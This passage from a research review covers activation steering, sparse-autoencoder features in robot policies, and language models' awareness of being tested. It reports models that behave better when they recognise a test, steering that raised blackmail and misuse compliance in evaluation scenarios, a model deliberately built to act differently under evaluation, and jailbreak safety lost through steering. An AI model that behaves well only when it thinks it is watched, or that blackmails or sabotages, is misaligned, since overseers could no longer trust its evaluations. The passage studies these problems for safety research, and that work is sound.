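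Even patching can put a network into a state it would never normally reach. Replacing the activity of the 11 cheese-tracking channels could leave them recording cheese in one place while the rest of the network records it in another. Ablation has a similar problem, since setting the network's record of the wall to 0, for example, creates a value that never occurs in training. The network's response to such a state may be weak evidence of how it normally makes decisions.

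Turner was surprised that the vectors worked, since nothing in training had prepared the network for them. In one maze, the mouse still behaved fairly sensibly with ten times the top-right vector, but not with twenty times. Random changes about as large as the cheese vector made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the cheese vector's effect did not come just from disturbing the network. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* suggests one condition for success. Adding a vector moves the activity in a straight line, which works when the network represents the concept along a straight line. If the representation curves, the same edit could move the activity away from states the network normally reaches.

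### Edits that change more than their target

An edit can also affect behaviour the researcher did not mean to change. Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied this problem in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, using four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They tried to reduce over-refusal, in which a model rejects a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, for example when a user asks for help making a realistic prop knife for a play.

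The researchers compared five steering methods. The simplest takes the average internal activity for examples of the desired behaviour, subtracts the average for examples of the unwanted behaviour, and adds the resulting vector to the model's activity as it runs. In the main experiment, they also tried to preserve proper refusals. For four of the methods, they included harmful requests paired with refusals among the examples of desired behaviour. The fifth method removed any part of the steering vector that pointed along the direction for genuine refusals.

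The researchers checked for side effects in three ways. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it preserves closely related behaviour, here refusing harmful requests. Robust specificity means this behaviour persists in altered conditions. They tested robust specificity by combining 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

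The table gives the results for the simplest method. The first measure is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered. The other two are safety scores, where 1 means a separate model detected no harm in the responses.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
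| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Steering had the intended effect on the harmless requests and usually had little effect on ordinary harmful ones. With jailbreaks, however, safety fell by 0.05 to 0.30 for every combination of model and method. Steering mostly preserved general abilities, although one method cut the Qwen model's score on a broad knowledge test from 0.62 to 0.33.

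Goyal and Daumé found a similar problem when they steered models to rely more on information supplied with a question. The models became better at using relevant information and could still answer from memory when they received none, but they also became more vulnerable to irrelevant or misleading information.

To explain the effect on jailbreaks, the researchers plotted activity in one layer of the Qwen model. Harmful requests with jailbreaks lay close to harmless requests, so an edit that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests could easily do the same for harmful ones with jailbreaks. This explanation is plausible, but the plot reduces the layer's activity to two dimensions, which may hide differences that later layers can use.

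Goyal and Daumé tested steering as a way to control models, but their result also matters when researchers use steering to find out what an agent relies on. Suppose a researcher adds a vector meant to represent the wall and the agent changes direction. If the vector also alters how the agent responds to the coin, the researcher can't attribute the change to the wall alone. Testing the edit on familiar levels may not expose this problem, just as testing with ordinary harmful requests did not expose the loss of safety under jailbreaks.

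## Which of a robot policy's learned features are tied to its training demonstrations?

Researchers had to choose a difference to study, such as a maze with and without cheese, before they could make a steering vector for the maze network. A sparse autoencoder can find thousands of candidate features without anyone naming them in advance. Several teams have used autoencoders on vision-language-action models, which usually learn from recorded demonstrations of a robot doing a task. A policy trained this way might learn a grasping feature that works with many objects, or one that responds only to a particular bowl on a particular table.

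In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) tried to sort features into these two groups, which they call general and memorised. They mainly studied π0.5. Its backbone, a vision-language model, processes the camera images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, uses the result to generate movements.

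### Training an autoencoder on a robot policy

Physical Intelligence, which developed π0.5, had fine-tuned (further trained) one version on LIBERO's simulated tasks and another on DROID, a collection of recordings from real robots in many places. Swann and colleagues ran each version on recorded episodes and saved its internal activity. They used 1,693 LIBERO episodes covering 40 tasks and 2,000 DROID episodes covering 1,545 tasks, out of DROID's roughly 75,000 episodes.

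At each time step, a backbone layer produces 2,048 numbers for each of several hundred tokens, the small pieces into which the model divides the images and the instruction. The researchers averaged over the tokens to get a single list of 2,048 numbers, h. The autoencoder processes h in three steps:

1. An encoder converts h into 2,048 feature activations.
2. The autoencoder keeps the 100 largest activations and sets the rest to zero.
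3. A decoder multiplies each remaining activation by that feature's direction, a fixed list of 2,048 numbers, and adds up the results to produce a reconstruction, ĥ.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². A small extra loss term trains inactive features to explain some of the remaining error, which helps keep them from going permanently unused. Training uses no labels for objects, movements or tasks, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

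Autoencoders for language models usually have many more features than the layer has dimensions. For robot policies, Swann and colleagues found that larger autoencoders left more features permanently inactive, probably because robotics datasets are much smaller than language datasets.

### Four measures of generality

The researchers describe each feature's activity with four measures. A feature is active at some point in M of N episodes, and an onset is a moment when it switches on.

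- **Episode coverage:** c = M / N
- **Mean onset count:** o = total onsets / M
- **Mean activation magnitude:** a = sum of activations / number of active time steps
- **Relative run length:** r = average of (length of an unbroken active period / length of the episode)

A general grasping feature should switch on briefly in many episodes, and more than once in an episode if the robot has to move several objects. A memorised feature typically stays active through much of one episode, or through much of a few episodes that share a scene.

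For each dataset, the researchers labelled 15 features as general and 15 as memorised. They looked at when each feature was active in a randomly chosen episode and in the ten episodes that activated it most strongly, and left out ambiguous features. They then fitted a logistic regression to the labels:

LIBERO: P(general) = sigmoid(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r)

DROID: P(general) = sigmoid(−1.78 + 0.74o + 2.36c + 0.35a − 1.04r)

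The researchers held out each feature in turn and predicted its label from the others. The LIBERO classifier was right for all 30 features and the DROID classifier for 29. The test was fairly easy, because the researchers had consulted the same measures when assigning the labels and had excluded the difficult cases.

Two features show how the formulas work and where they fail. One is active during the first 20 time steps of many LIBERO episodes, apparently when the arm is in its starting position. The other is active when the robot grasps a lid in a DROID episode. It is active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions mention a lid and in 336 others, such as those where the robot has to open a pot. Its coverage is therefore 452/2,000 = 0.226.

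| Measure | Starting-position feature (LIBERO) | Lid feature (DROID) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean onset count | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Episode coverage | 0.732 | 0.226 |
| Mean activation magnitude | 0.037 | 0.065 |
| Relative run length | 0.127 | 0.990 |
| P(general), from the formula | 0.27 | 0.18 |

For the starting-position feature, the sum is −4.20 + 1.89 + 1.32 + 0.02 − 0.05 = −1.02, which gives a probability of 0.27. The classifier therefore classifies both features as memorised, although each responds to the same thing in many scenes. Swann and colleagues discuss these errors and conclude that they probably undercounted general features. The LIBERO formula gives especially low scores to features with one onset per episode. Even if such a feature appeared in every episode, it would score below 0.5 unless its mean activation were about 1 or higher.

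### How many features look memorised

The classifiers labelled the great majority of features as memorised in every policy.

| Policy and data | Layers | Active features | General features | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, one group of LIBERO tasks | 8 | 1,775 | 8 | 99.55% |
| OpenVLA, one group of LIBERO tasks | Five layers | 9,389 | 42 | 99.55% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 5 | 2,044 | 32 | 98.43% |
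| π0.5, LIBERO | Four backbone layers | 7,175 | 188 | 97.37% |
| π0.5, DROID | 5 | 2,046 | 104 | 94.92% |
| π0.5, DROID | Four backbone layers | 6,649 | 719 | 89.19% |

The share of general features varies by layer. In layer 5 of π0.5's backbone, 1.6% of LIBERO features and 5.1% of DROID features were general, compared with 3.0% and 13.4% in the three other backbone layers combined.

Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied training data produce more general features. This is plausible, but their comparison between LIBERO and DROID uses a different classifier for each dataset. Applying the DROID classifier to the starting-position feature's values raises its probability of being general from 0.27 to 0.64, so some of the difference between the datasets could come from the classifiers. In the OpenVLA comparison, the policy may have been running on tasks it had not trained on,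 because the paper names a version fine-tuned on LIBERO's Spatial tasks but takes its activity from the Goal tasks.

Comparing policies within DROID avoids the change of classifier. The median probability that a feature was general was 0.190 after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning and 0.181 after 90,000. It was 0.206 in a policy trained with knowledge insulation, which is meant to preserve the backbone's existing abilities. These differences are in the expected direction but very small, and the researchers call for a more rigorous test before anyone uses the measures to predict generalisation. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has already adopted the four measures and three others to compare types of robot model.

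A memorised feature can still be intelligible. Swann and colleagues inspected 120 randomly chosen features and found that 95 of them (79%) consistently matched a recognisable event or visual state. The share of features that are memorised does not measure how much the robot's behaviour depends on them, because it counts every feature equally, regardless of how much each one affects the robot's movements.

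### Steering with general features

To test whether a feature affects behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of its decoder direction to the policy's activity from the tenth time step until the end of the episode. They used two features from layer 5 that were active in more than 99% of LIBERO episodes.

One feature is normally active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. Strengthening this feature made the robot move to the object and hover over it without picking it up in each of three tasks. The other feature is active while the robot carries an object, and becomes stronger near the destination. Strengthening it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one task the robot hit the basket and pushed it aside.

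These results fit the interpretations well, and the same feature had a similar effect in different tasks. But the results are examples from a few tasks, and Swann and colleagues report that many features with clear patterns of activity had weak or unpredictable effects when used for steering. Steering with memorised features sometimes pushed the robot in a particular direction and sometimes seemed to make it repeat a learned movement.

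The researchers also steered with randomly chosen features from different layers. Steering with features from the backbone's last layer did not move the arm at all. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that π0.5 discards that layer's final output. The four-layer totals above therefore include up to 2,048 features that cannot affect the robot's movements, which is a good reason not to read the share of memorised features as a share of behaviour.

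### Replaying one task during another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced much larger parts of a policy's activity. They recorded the policy's activity while it performed task A in scene A, then gave it scene B and the instruction for task B. At every time step in scene B, they overwrote some of its activity with the recording. This extends activation patching from one decision to a whole episode. In π0.5, they overwrote the activity of the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 positions that the expert uses to generate the next 50 movements.

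They reasoned that if the activity represented the task in terms of an object, the robot would look for that object in the new scene. If the activity represented a path to fixed coordinates, the robot would repeat its movement from scene A.

They scored each action by its cosine similarity to the actions in ordinary runs of the two tasks. Cosine similarity is 1 when two actions point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For each time step,

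Δ = cos(action with injection, action in task A) − cos(action with injection, action in task B)

The override rate is the share of time steps with Δ > 0.05, after excluding near-ties (Δ between −0.05 and 0.05). Similarities of 0.90 and 0.20 give a Δ of 0.70, so the step counts as an override. Similarities of 0.62 and 0.60 give a Δ of 0.02, so the step is excluded.

Across 1,968 episodes, π0.5 had an override rate of 99.6% and completed task B in only 2.6% of them. (Grant and colleagues define the rate over time steps but also describe the 99.6% as a share of episodes.) The override rate was 52.1% for SmolVLA, a smaller policy, and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5, a policy for humanoid robots. Neither completed task B in any episode.

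Excluding near-ties makes little difference for π0.5 but a great deal for some other policies.

| Policy | Override rate without near-ties | Near-ties | Override rate with all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 20.9% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 60.0% | 39.5% |

X-VLA's 99.8% override rate covers only the 40% of steps where the two tasks could be told apart. Counting every step lowers the rate to 39.5%, because near-ties then count as overrides only when Δ is above zero, which was rare. This lower rate may be too low, since a near-tie can mean that both tasks call for the same movement. Either rate should be reported with the share of near-ties.

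The choice of similarity measure can matter even more. When Grant and colleagues compared the direction in which GR00T's gripper was moving, instead of its full action, the override rate was 6.7% with all steps included, down from 57.0%. Only 5.6% of the steps were near-ties, so ties cannot explain most of the drop.

SmolVLA's 52.1% also combines two experiments. The rate was 78.6% when the researchers injected activity into the action expert and 25.6% when they injected it into the vision-language part. The 78.6% figure is the better comparison with π0.5, where they injected activity only into the action expert. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its design, in which layers of the two parts alternate in exchanging information. But for technical reasons they replaced only one component's contribution to each SmolVLA layer and left the rest in place, which could also have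 weakened the effect.

The content of the recording mattered. When the researchers injected random activity of the same size into π0.5, the override rate was 45.5% in 200 episodes, close to chance. They also compared the arm's whole path, allowing for differences in speed. The path was closer to task A's in 90.7% of episodes from one group of LIBERO tasks, but in only 11 of 24 episodes from the group with the longest tasks.

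### The same test on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the injection with π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. Its tasks included putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking two blocks. When they injected activity from block stacking while instructing the arm to move the toy, it tried to stack the blocks in 26 of 26 runs. The reverse injection worked in 18 of 26 runs. The arm never performed the wrong task in 49 runs without injection, and did so once in 48 runs with random activity injected.

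The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording and injected the recorded activity again. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position, closed its gripper and then released there. If another block was in that place, the arm picked it up. Otherwise, the gripper closed on empty air.

These results show that the injected activity specifies a particular movement, which no longer adjusts to the camera input. Grant and colleagues take them as evidence that the policy's movements are tied to fixed positions in its workspace. But the injection replaces the last two layers of the action expert, so the policy has almost no computation left to adapt the movement to the new scene. Even a policy that had correctly located the object in scene A and computed its movement from that location would probably repeat the same movement under this test.

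The physical arm provides evidence for this alternative. Without injection, it went to the displaced object, so the policy could update the target from its camera images, at least over this distance, and the injection removed that ability. In simulation, the override rate did not change when the researchers cut the fine-tuning data to a tenth, which also supports the alternative. That result would be more surprising if the rate measured how strongly the policy had memorised its demonstrations than if it mainly reflected where in the network the movement is represented.

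Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that the activity might specify positions relative to the scene instead of the workspace. Moving the entire simulated scene without changing its layout would distinguish the two, but they did not try it. The LIBERO-PRO tests by Zhou and colleagues remain better evidence that some policies depend on training positions. In those tests, robots reached for an object's usual place without anyone altering their internal activity.

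### Can steering separate an object from its usual place?

Grant and colleagues injected whole layers because they believe steering a single feature cannot answer the question. Each object always appears in the same location in the demonstrations, so they think every learned feature will combine the two. As with the coin and the wall, a feature that is active when the gripper is above a bowl might represent the bowl or the place where the bowl usually stands.

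Swann and colleagues' grasping feature was active across different scenes and objects, which seems to contradict this, but the policy might still find the object in each scene from a memorised location. In each LIBERO scene they tested, the object was in roughly its usual position, so when the steered robot hovered over the bowl, it was also hovering over the bowl's training location.

Grant and colleagues' claim about every learned feature is also too strong. A policy can learn features that respond to an object wherever it is if that object appears in many places across the demonstrations, which is more likely in DROID's varied recordings. Grant and colleagues themselves report that a later version of Swann's work used features to steer which object a physical robot chose when it had no instruction.

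A more direct test would be to move the object before steering. The feature would be using the object's current location if the robot hovered over the new position, whereas hovering over the old one would mean the policy was relying on the location from training. The test would also need a run without steering, to check whether the policy could find the moved object at all.

In another experiment, Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler words and added a single direction to an early layer of the backbone. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 with the filler alone, 6 with a random direction and 139 with the real instruction. An early edit can therefore select the task while the policy still computes the movement, whereas an edit to the last layers largely fixes the movement itself. The researchers calculated the direction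 from runs in the same scene, so this experiment also can't show whether the direction represents objects or their locations.

### Starting from events in the robot's movement

Swann and colleagues chose features by their patterns of activity and then interpreted them by watching recordings. Jin and colleagues instead identified important moments in the robot's movement first, without using the autoencoder, and then searched for features whose activity changed at those moments.

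The researchers reduced the gripper's path to the fewest points that, joined by straight lines, stayed within a set distance of the original. These points often fall where the robot grasps, lifts or releases something. They grouped similar points within each task using the camera images, the robot's position and how far the task had progressed, and kept groups that appeared in at least half of the episodes. They call these groups events. Because the points come only from the gripper's path, the method can miss an event such as an object slipping.

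Next, they ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at events. They compared this ranking with two others, one by average activity near events and one by average activity throughout the task. They then set the top features to zero, one at a time, and measured how often the robot succeeded. The table gives results for three layers.

| Part of policy | No edit | Changes at events | Most active near events | Most active overall | Random features |
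|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, features that changed at events mattered much more than features that were very active. In π0.5's backbone, removing any single feature had little effect, perhaps because several features carry similar information. In the action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail, so the test could not show which ranking was most informative. Success rates also don't capture smaller effects. Amplifying one action-expert feature by half made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 centimetres higher on average, but it still completed all 20 trials.

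Jin and colleagues then tested whether the important features were task-specific. They took the top feature for each of 30 events and suppressed it both in the task where they found it and in a different one. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. With a milder edit to π0.5's action expert, it fell by 24.0 points in the original task and 26.9 in the other.

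The robots therefore depended on features shared between tasks. This is compatible with Swann and colleagues' finding that general features are rare, because a policy could depend heavily on just a few general features. But all of these tasks came from the same LIBERO group, and none had altered scenes, so we can't tell from this result whether the shared features would keep working if an object moved.

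The autoencoder's features were also not uniquely important. Jin and colleagues compared suppressing a feature in π0.5's action expert with changing other directions by the same amount. Suppressing the autoencoder feature reduced success from 99.0% to 77.0%. Changing a random direction reduced it to 89.0%, and changing a direction from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduced it to 79.5%. An autoencoder's main advantage may be that people can interpret its features. Swann and colleagues say they chose one partly because principal component analysis did not produce recognisable patterns in their early attempts.

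### Different autoencoders learn different features

Features are harder to interpret if a second autoencoder trained on the same activity learns different ones. Jin and colleagues trained three autoencoders on one layer of OpenVLA and three on one layer of π0.5's action expert, varying only the random seed within each set. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity about equally well. But when the researchers matched features by decoder direction, any two autoencoders in the same set shared at most two of their top five features, and sometimes none.

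One reason is that the same activity can have several good descriptions. One autoencoder might use a single feature for grasping a bowl, while another uses separate features for closing the gripper and seeing the bowl. Both can reconstruct the activity accurately, but counting their features would give different totals.

Swann and colleagues report a more encouraging result for seven autoencoders trained on layer 5 of π0.5's backbone, where the strongest features in an example episode reappeared across seeds with similar patterns over time. Both findings may be correct, since the teams studied different layers and used different tests. Two features can be active at the same moments but have different decoder directions, and only the direction determines a feature's effect when it is used for steering. Researchers could classify each seed's features separately and compare the totals to find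 out how much differences between seeds affect the shares of memorised features.

Averaging over tokens also affects which features an autoencoder can find. Grant and colleagues trained autoencoders on π0.5 with and without averaging, then replaced the policy's activity with each reconstruction. In the action expert, the robot succeeded 81.3% of the time without averaging and 3.3% with it. In the backbone, averaged reconstructions reduced success to zero at every layer from 0 to 12. The features that Swann and colleagues studied most closely come from an autoencoder trained on averaged activity from layer 5. Their steering results are still valid because they never replaced the policy's activity with the autoencoder's reconstructions. However, their counts leave out any feature that depends on differences between tokens, such as where in the image an object appears.

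Three autoencoders for π0.5's action expert all found features that the policy needed, even though they divided its activity differently. Jin and colleagues selected the top three features from each autoencoder and tested them from new starting positions. Removing a feature reduced success by an average of 67.0 to 88.7 percentage points, depending on the autoencoder.

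## Do language models act on signs that a situation is a test or resembles their training?

A language model's behavior may depend on signs that a situation is a test, such as a made-up web address or an implausibly dramatic request, just as a robot policy's behavior can depend on where an object stood in its demonstrations. Researchers call a model's recognition of these signs evaluation awareness, a term that does not imply the model is conscious. They measure it from what the model writes or from its internal activity. Developers judge a model's safety largely by testing it, so if its good conduct depends on signs of a test, the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

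As in the coin game, how well test results carry over to ordinary use depends on how much a sign of a test changes the model's behavior and how much more often that sign appears in tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases that contain the sign and in 9% of otherwise identical cases without it. If the sign appears in 90% of tests but only 5% of ordinary use, the model misbehaves in 1.8% of tests and 8.6% of ordinary use. The gap of 6.8 points is the sign's 8-point effect multiplied by 0.85, the difference in how often the sign appears.

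### A model built to behave differently in tests

Researchers rarely know in advance whether a model responds to signs of a test, so Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, built one that does. They used type hints, which are harmless, easily counted notes in Python code stating what kind of value a variable holds. They first trained a language model on documents saying that it writes type hints in tests but not in ordinary use, and that a particular cue always means a test. They then trained it further to encourage type hints in test settings. The resulting model wrote them more often in tests than in ordinary use.

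When the researchers steered the model by adding a suitable vector to its activity, it wrote code as it did in ordinary use, even when the cue was present. They had made this vector from the original model, before the extra training. A vector made from the trained model might have captured only its new habit of writing type hints. The original model had no such habit, so the vector probably acted on a more general representation of tests. Steering can therefore reveal a simple, planted dependence, but a dependence that arises in ordinary training may involve many signs and be harder to suppress.

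### Forged documents and fictional names

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, examined whether models act on signs of a test when nobody has deliberately trained them to. They studied the open reasoning models QwQ, Qwen3 and Distill-Qwen. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can search those steps for mentions of a test.

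The researchers started with 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair mentioned a plausible website or organisation, and the other mentioned an obviously fictional one. A separate language model marked passages of reasoning that suggested the request was a test. The researchers averaged the internal activity over each passage and trained a probe to tell these passages from ordinary reasoning about the task. Its accuracy on held-out passages was between 92.7% and 95.4%, depending on the model. The probe responded consistently to words such as "testing", so it may be better at detecting written mentions of a test than at detecting recognition the model never expresses.

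The researchers then edited the models' weights. They found the 800 rows most closely aligned with the probe's direction for awareness and added a multiple of that direction to them or subtracted it. On held-out requests, subtracting it cut the share of QwQ's responses that mentioned a test from 17.7% to 0.8%, while adding it raised the share to 57.9%. In the other two models, the share also fell with subtraction and rose with addition.

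Abdelnabi and Salem tested models' behavior with 150 pairs of prompts that asked the model to use a tool for something harmful, such as forging an academic transcript. In each pair, one prompt named a real institution and the other a fictional one, such as "Test University". The table shows the share of prompts on which each model made the tool call.

| Model and edit | Real name | Fictional name | Difference (points) |
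|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, no edit | 36.2% | 69.7% | 33.5 |
| QwQ, less aware | 28.8% | 53.0% | 24.2 |
| QwQ, more aware | 56.3% | 85.2% | 28.9 |
| Qwen3, no edit | 20.1% | 37.5% | 17.4 |
| Qwen3, less aware | 41.8% | 68.0% | 26.2 |
| Qwen3, more aware | 22.2% | 42.2% | 20.0 |
| Distill-Qwen, no edit | 12.0% | 20.8% | 8.8 |
| Distill-Qwen, less aware | 9.4% | 15.4% | 6.0 |
| Distill-Qwen, more aware | 27.5% | 40.2% | 12.7 |

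The prompts are counterfactual pairs, but the name "Test University" both suggests a test and makes the forgery less harmful, because a transcript from a university that doesn't exist is of little use. A model could respond only to the reduced harm and still produce the pattern in the unedited rows.

The edits give more direct evidence, but the results are mixed. Increasing awareness made all three models more likely to take harmful actions, perhaps because actions in a test have no real consequences. Reducing it made QwQ and Distill-Qwen less likely to do so, but roughly doubled Qwen3's compliance when the name was real. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that awareness had been limiting Qwen3's compliance.

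Editing the models to reduce their awareness of being tested shrank the gap between real and fictional names by about 30% in QwQ and Distill-Qwen but widened it by half in Qwen3. The gap should have closed if the names mattered only as signs of a test, so either they also mattered for other reasons or the edited models could still recognise a test. The edits to reduce awareness used a multiplier of up to 0.35, compared with 0.07 for the edits to increase it. Qwen3's extra compliance could therefore come partly from the larger edit weakening its refusals in general.

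Increasing QwQ's awareness of being tested made it less cautious in the tool tasks, although in the original set of requests awareness was associated with more caution. There, QwQ carried out 16.4% of the requests behind passages that mentioned a test and 38.8% of those behind the other passages. Abdelnabi and Salem attribute this difference to the requests themselves, since the less harmful ones were probably less likely to make the model suspicious.

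A model that wrongly treats a real situation as a test could therefore do harm it would otherwise avoid. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes an incident in which an agent took real-world actions during testing. The institute could not yet determine how far the agent had treated the situation as fictional.

### Steering before a model's release

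Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also uses steering to check whether good test results depend on the model's awareness of being tested, and publishes the findings in system cards, which describe a model's testing. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* summarises the results in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read emails designed to lure it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

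On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% without steering to roughly 8% when an awareness vector was subtracted. If the vector changed only awareness, the original 0% was partly a response to signs of a test. The 8% figure does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the tests are designed to provoke misconduct. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the same model, could not rule out that awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

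This problem has also kept Anthropic from publishing the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three extreme scenarios, which involved blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage that the software developer Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that the model often said the scenarios were tests. Anthropic expected the model to recognise them even when it didn't say so, because the suite consisted of many variants of the same three stories.

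Claude Opus 4.6 showed a weaker effect. According to its system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misconduct, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from a system's operator. Results on other tests changed little. The steering reduced what the model said about tests but had less effect on awareness it did not express, so the measured increases could understate the effect. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that Apollo Research gave the model's awareness as a reason it could not properly assess its alignment.

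Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions testing far more often than earlier models did, but has found only modest effects on its behaviour so far. How often a model mentions a test is therefore a poor guide to how much its behaviour depends on being tested. Counting mentions can also miss cases where a model recognises a test without saying so, which is one reason *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that a later system card underestimates awareness.

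The Opus 4.6 card also offers a more benign explanation for its results. Identifying a request as a possible test could be part of how the model recognises misuse, so it would do the same with real misuse. Suppressing this step would then make the model look worse than it is in ordinary use. To decide between the explanations, researchers need to know whether the model also identifies requests as possible tests when it isn't being tested.

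### How recognisable are the tests?

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between signs of a test in the task and signs in the environment. A request to change another model's values may look like a test in any environment, while an implausible response from a tool reveals that the environment is simulated.

The researchers collected records of UK AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They summarised the tasks and gave them to models in a simulated version of Claude Code, where another language model played the user and generated the tool outputs. They also used the simulation for scenarios in which an agent inside an AI company could sabotage safety research. The real and simulated coding sessions therefore had the same kind of task in different environments, while the sabotage scenarios also had a different task.

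Models then read two transcripts and chose the one more likely to come from a test. On the ordinary coding tasks, most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But every model judged the sabotage scenarios more test-like than the real transcripts. In this simulation, the task was a stronger sign of a test than the environment was. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reaches a similar conclusion for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their awareness of being tested depended on the plausibility of the task, not the realism of the scenario.

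A test can still be informative if the task itself makes the model suspect that it is being tested. If people give the model the same tasks in ordinary use, it should be just as suspicious there, so its behavior in the test should still be representative. This is harder to judge for tasks that a model has so far been given only in tests, such as research inside an AI company, because nobody yet knows how often it would treat the real version as a test.

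Souly and colleagues also counted how often the models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. The model running the simulation can rewind a conversation and try again when such a mention appears, so counting only the final versions would give too low a figure, and the researchers also report averages over all versions.

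They found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, although they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when confident of escaping detection. Models that cannot identify a test when asked may still represent internally whether a prompt is a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in Llama-3.3-70B. Like other probe results, this does not show that the model's behavior depends on the difference.

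### When an unrelated vector has the same effect

Steering can show that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior, but only if the steering vector changes little else. Researchers usually check this with a control vector of similar size that should be unrelated to tests and so should affect behavior much less.

UK AISI's Model Transparency Team used this check when it repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in the blackmail scenario. The details come from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the team's post, so they deserve some caution. One control vector, made from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf, reportedly changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector designed to suppress awareness. The team also monitored performance on mathematics and tool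 use to check that steering had not badly damaged the model.

Suppose researchers test one designed vector alongside 19 controls. If the designed vector were no different from the controls, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest effect, so ranking first would be fairly good evidence that it is different. If five controls had effects at least as large, the chance of ranking sixth or higher would be 6 in 20, and the result would be unremarkable. Comparing the designed vector with a single control, or with the average of several, could hide the fact that some controls matched or exceeded it.

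The direction of the book vector's effect makes the results even harder to interpret. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail and many statements that the situation was a test. The vector may have accidentally altered the model's awareness of being tested, in which case it was a bad control, but its results still fit the idea that this awareness prevents blackmail. Or it may have changed the tendency to blackmail directly, with the statements about testing as a side effect.

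Researchers could test these explanations by removing from the book vector any part that points along the direction for awareness. If the remaining vector no longer affected blackmail, the first explanation would be more likely. The result might be hard to interpret, however, because in the same experiments some vectors reduced statements about testing and also reduced misconduct in the cases without such statements, and stronger steering did not always produce a larger change in the same direction.

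According to Smith, the team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably detect a real dependence on signs of a test. That seems reasonable, especially because Hua and colleagues' vector worked in a model where the dependence was known. But the size of the effect is much less certain, because an increase from 0% to 8% could come from reduced awareness, a direct effect on misconduct, or both. Abdelnabi and Salem's main comparison has the same problem, because it does not include an edit of equal size in an unrelated direction. Goyal and Daumé had already found that steering can weaken safeguards it was not meant to affect.

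The choice of control also matters, because a random direction may be too weak a test. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) note that a network's later layers may barely respond to a random direction. They instead subtract the network's activity at one randomly chosen point in a text from its activity at another, which is more likely to give a direction the network uses. The book vector is also a difference between two real states, which may be why it was a stricter test than random noise.

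### Signs that resemble training

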